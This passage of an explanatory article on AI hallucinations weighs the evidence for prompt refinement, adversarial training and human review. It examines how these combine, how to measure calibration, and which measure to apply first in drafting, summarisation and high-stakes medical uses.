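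loss = − sum over pieces of text of [ *φ* × log *p* + (1 − *φ*) × log(1 − *p*) ]

Here *p* is the probability the model gives a piece of text, and *φ* is 1 if the piece comes from the true sentence and 0 if it comes from the false one. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to true pieces and less to false ones. This resembles adversarial training because the program looks for false material that is likely to confuse the model.

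Sun and colleagues used BART, a much older kind of language model, and conversations about Wikipedia topics, not healthcare. They reported gains of 5–15% in the quality and relevancy of responses, not a 15–25% fall in hallucinations. The review also cites *Iter-AHMCL* (2024), which keeps whichever version of the model scores best on TruthfulQA, so its result on that test is probably inflated.

Basu and Huynh mention adversarial training, but they describe it as evaluating how models respond to nonsensical or illogical inputs, which is adversarial testing. The 15–25% figure is therefore not direct evidence about adversarial training.

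They also say a study found a 21.5% improvement in detecting hallucinations between model versions. That study, *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025), found almost the opposite. For 81 of 376 prompts (21.5%), GPT-3.5 gave an appropriate response but at least one newer model did not. "Inappropriate" also covered unsafe advice, bias and privacy breaches, and about half of the inappropriate responses contained hallucinations. The newer models still did better overall.

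Even accurate percentage reductions would be hard to rank because the starting error rates differ so much. In a sample of 200 BART responses, Sun and colleagues counted 24% as factually wrong and another 27% as irrelevant or out of context, and called both hallucinations. Ji and colleagues started with hallucinations in about 8% of ChatGPT's sentences. A 20% reduction would remove about 10 percentage points from BART's combined rate but less than 2 from ChatGPT's. It might also be easier to achieve with BART, since a poor model probably makes more errors that are simple to correct.

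Basu and Huynh acknowledge that the studies were too different to combine statistically in a meta-analysis. They rated only 11 of the 44 as high quality, and most studies described effectiveness in words rather than with standard measures. The review is useful as a catalogue of strategies, but its percentages are not a sound basis for choosing between training, prompts and human review.

### What happens when the measures are combined?

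An organisation can use all three approaches together. With invented figures, suppose a model gives 10,000 answers and 10% are wrong:

1. The model starts with 1,000 errors.
2. A better prompt removes a third of them, leaving 667.
3. Adversarial training removes half of the remainder, leaving 333.
4. Reviewers catch 80% of what is left, and 67 errors reach users.

The error rate falls from 10% to 0.67%. This calculation assumes that each measure works as well on the errors left by the earlier ones as it did when tested alone, but the measures may all remove the same easy errors.

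Suppose the 1,000 errors are ranked from easiest to hardest to remove, and each measure removes the easiest ones first. On its own, the prompt would remove the first 333, training the first 500, and reviewers the first 800.

| Errors remaining | Measures work independently | Measures remove the same easy errors |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| After the better prompt | 667 | 667 |
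| After training | 333 | 500 |
| After review | 67 | 200 |

Three times as many errors now reach users. The reviewers catch 300 of the 500 errors they see, or 60%, although they caught 80% in their own test. They would also have missed 200 errors without the new prompt or the training, so neither remedy makes users safer, though the reviewers do have fewer errors to correct.

The measures could also overlap as little as possible in the errors they remove. No errors would then remain, because the 333, 500 and 800 that they remove individually add up to more than 1,000. Tests of each measure alone therefore show only that between 0 and 200 errors will reach users.

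Chang and colleagues' results suggest that hard cases do overlap. They tried each prompt on four versions of ChatGPT, which gave inappropriate responses to between 16.5% and 25.8% of the prompts. If the failures had been independent, all four would have failed on fewer than one of the 376 prompts, but they all failed on 12. Related models probably share more weaknesses than a prompt and a human reviewer do, so the overlap between different kinds of measure may be smaller.

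Confident errors are especially likely to survive several checks, because measures of uncertainty miss them. Pesaranghader and Li recommend also measuring the expected calibration error, which requires answers that somebody has already marked. A program groups the answers by the model's confidence and calculates

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × | accuracy − average confidence |)

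If the model's average confidence in one group of answers is 92% but only 75% of them are right, the gap is 17 percentage points. The operator can tell from this gap that the model is overconfident, but not which answers are wrong.

Some measures add errors as well as removing them, as self-reflection did on some medical questions. An organisation should therefore count the errors that remain after the whole sequence of measures, then repeat the test with one measure left out at a time. If leaving out the new prompt makes no difference, there is little reason to keep paying for the extra text.

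### Should people fix the errors or manage them?

An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, argues that hallucination is fundamental to how language models work. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into a smaller set of numbers, so a model can't memorise everything. It also normally chooses its words partly at random. It might state a fact correctly 99% of the time and otherwise get it wrong, or answer a question correctly for 99% of its possible wordings and fail on the rest. The article therefore recommends several layers of protection, including better training, fact-checking programs, comparisons between models and human review.

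This is a strong argument for an organisation that uses a commercial model, because it can't rebuild the model and its users need protection now. But today's error rates aren't necessarily inevitable just because some errors are. The impossibility proofs don't establish a minimum rate for everyday questions, and the article gives rates from 2% for some short summaries to 50% for complex tasks in areas such as law and healthcare. In one study it cites, GPT-4 hallucinated in 28.6% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 39.6%. The better model's rate was more than a quarter lower, so at least that share of GPT-3.5's errors was not inherent.

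Kalai and colleagues put more hope in training and scoring. If influential tests stopped rewarding guesses, developers would have a reason to train models to admit uncertainty. Kalai's team doesn't promise that this would remove any particular share of errors, but there are some grounds for optimism in recent models, whose best score on AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, has risen sharply since 2025.

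Developers also changed the models in other ways, so it is unclear how much of that rise came from scoring. The best models are still far from eliminating errors on that test. When a model abstains, somebody else has to answer the request, and each application still needs its own penalty for wrong answers. Better scoring would make the error rate easier to manage but would not remove the need to manage it.

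Managing errors could also weaken the incentive to fix their causes. If a clinic's doctors correct enough notes to meet its limit, the clinic has little reason to pay for a better system. The doctors lose time making the corrections, and the supplier may never hear about them. The survey by Lamba and colleagues gives this argument some support, although they do not make it themselves. They found that most existing methods check a model's output instead of diagnosing the internal mechanisms that cause hallucinations. This may simply be because outside researchers often have access only to the output.

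Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, propose a way to manage errors that avoids some of this problem. Their system looks for the likely cause of each error in the model, its data or the context, and then chooses a matching remedy. For example, if a chatbot gives an old interest rate, connecting it to a current database addresses the cause, whereas retraining it would be inefficient because the rate will change again.

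Recorded errors can also become examples for adversarial training, but only if reviewers report the errors they correct. An organisation with a closed model still depends on the developer to fix the model itself. To maintain pressure to reduce errors, a clinic can count reviewers' time as part of the system's cost and lower its error limit as better models become available. The EU AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, which will prevent them from settling for a lenient limit.

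Developers have the strongest reason to fix errors, because their improvements reach every user of a model. The organisations that use the model have to decide what to do with the errors it makes today, so they have the strongest reason to manage them.

### Which measure should come first?

Prompt refinement is the best place to start for open-ended drafting, such as a first version of a speech. The writer can ask the model to leave a marked gap wherever it lacks a name, date or figure, and can immediately see whether this works. A strict confidence threshold could suppress useful ideas, and adversarial training is hard to justify when every request is different.

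The writer still has to check the draft, which can take longer than expected. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff made little use of the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time. A person may do better without the model if correcting a draft takes longer than writing one.

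When a model summarises a supplied document, the prompt should tell it to use only that document, because adding the instruction costs almost nothing. The first measure worth paying for is checking each statement against the source. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts that found one invented passage and six omissions. The invented passage recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. An automatic comparison with the patient's record might have helped that doctor.

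A source check does not find omissions. ACM Queue gives the example of a text on bacterial meningitis that recommends an antibiotic together with dexamethasone, a drug that reduces complications. A summary that mentions only the antibiotic is incomplete, but the source supports everything in it. *For the record* notes that omissions may be particularly hard for reviewers to identify because they must recognise what is absent. A clinic should therefore also give reviewers a list of items that every summary must cover. Not every omission matters, though. For the six omissions in the discharge drafts, doctors writing by hand left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes.

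When wrong advice can injure someone, managing the error rate should come before either remedy. ACM Queue gives the example of a claim that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). Insulin lowers blood sugar further, so following this advice could kill a patient. Before anyone relies on such a system, the organisation should set an error limit, test the system on labelled cases, and restrict it to the questions where it meets that limit. A qualified person should answer the rest.

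Basu and Huynh also recommend human oversight for high-stakes uses, but a reviewer's sign-off alone is weak protection because people can trust machines too readily. In one study that ACM Queue cites, people followed a robot's instructions in an emergency even though they had just seen it perform badly.

Better prompts and training are still valuable under a strict error limit, because they can increase the share of questions a system answers. Suppose a system can answer only 400 of 1,000 questions while keeping its error rate below 1%. If training removes some of its confident errors, it might answer 700 within the same limit. The users who receive answers are no safer than before, but more people get an answer without waiting for staff.

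Adversarial training is not the first remedy to try in any of these cases, because it takes more preparation and can increase over-refusal. It becomes worthwhile when the same kind of failure keeps recurring in the error records, a better prompt does not stop it, and the system handles enough requests to justify the extra preparation. A service that often receives requests confusing a drug's brand name with its generic name would be a good candidate.
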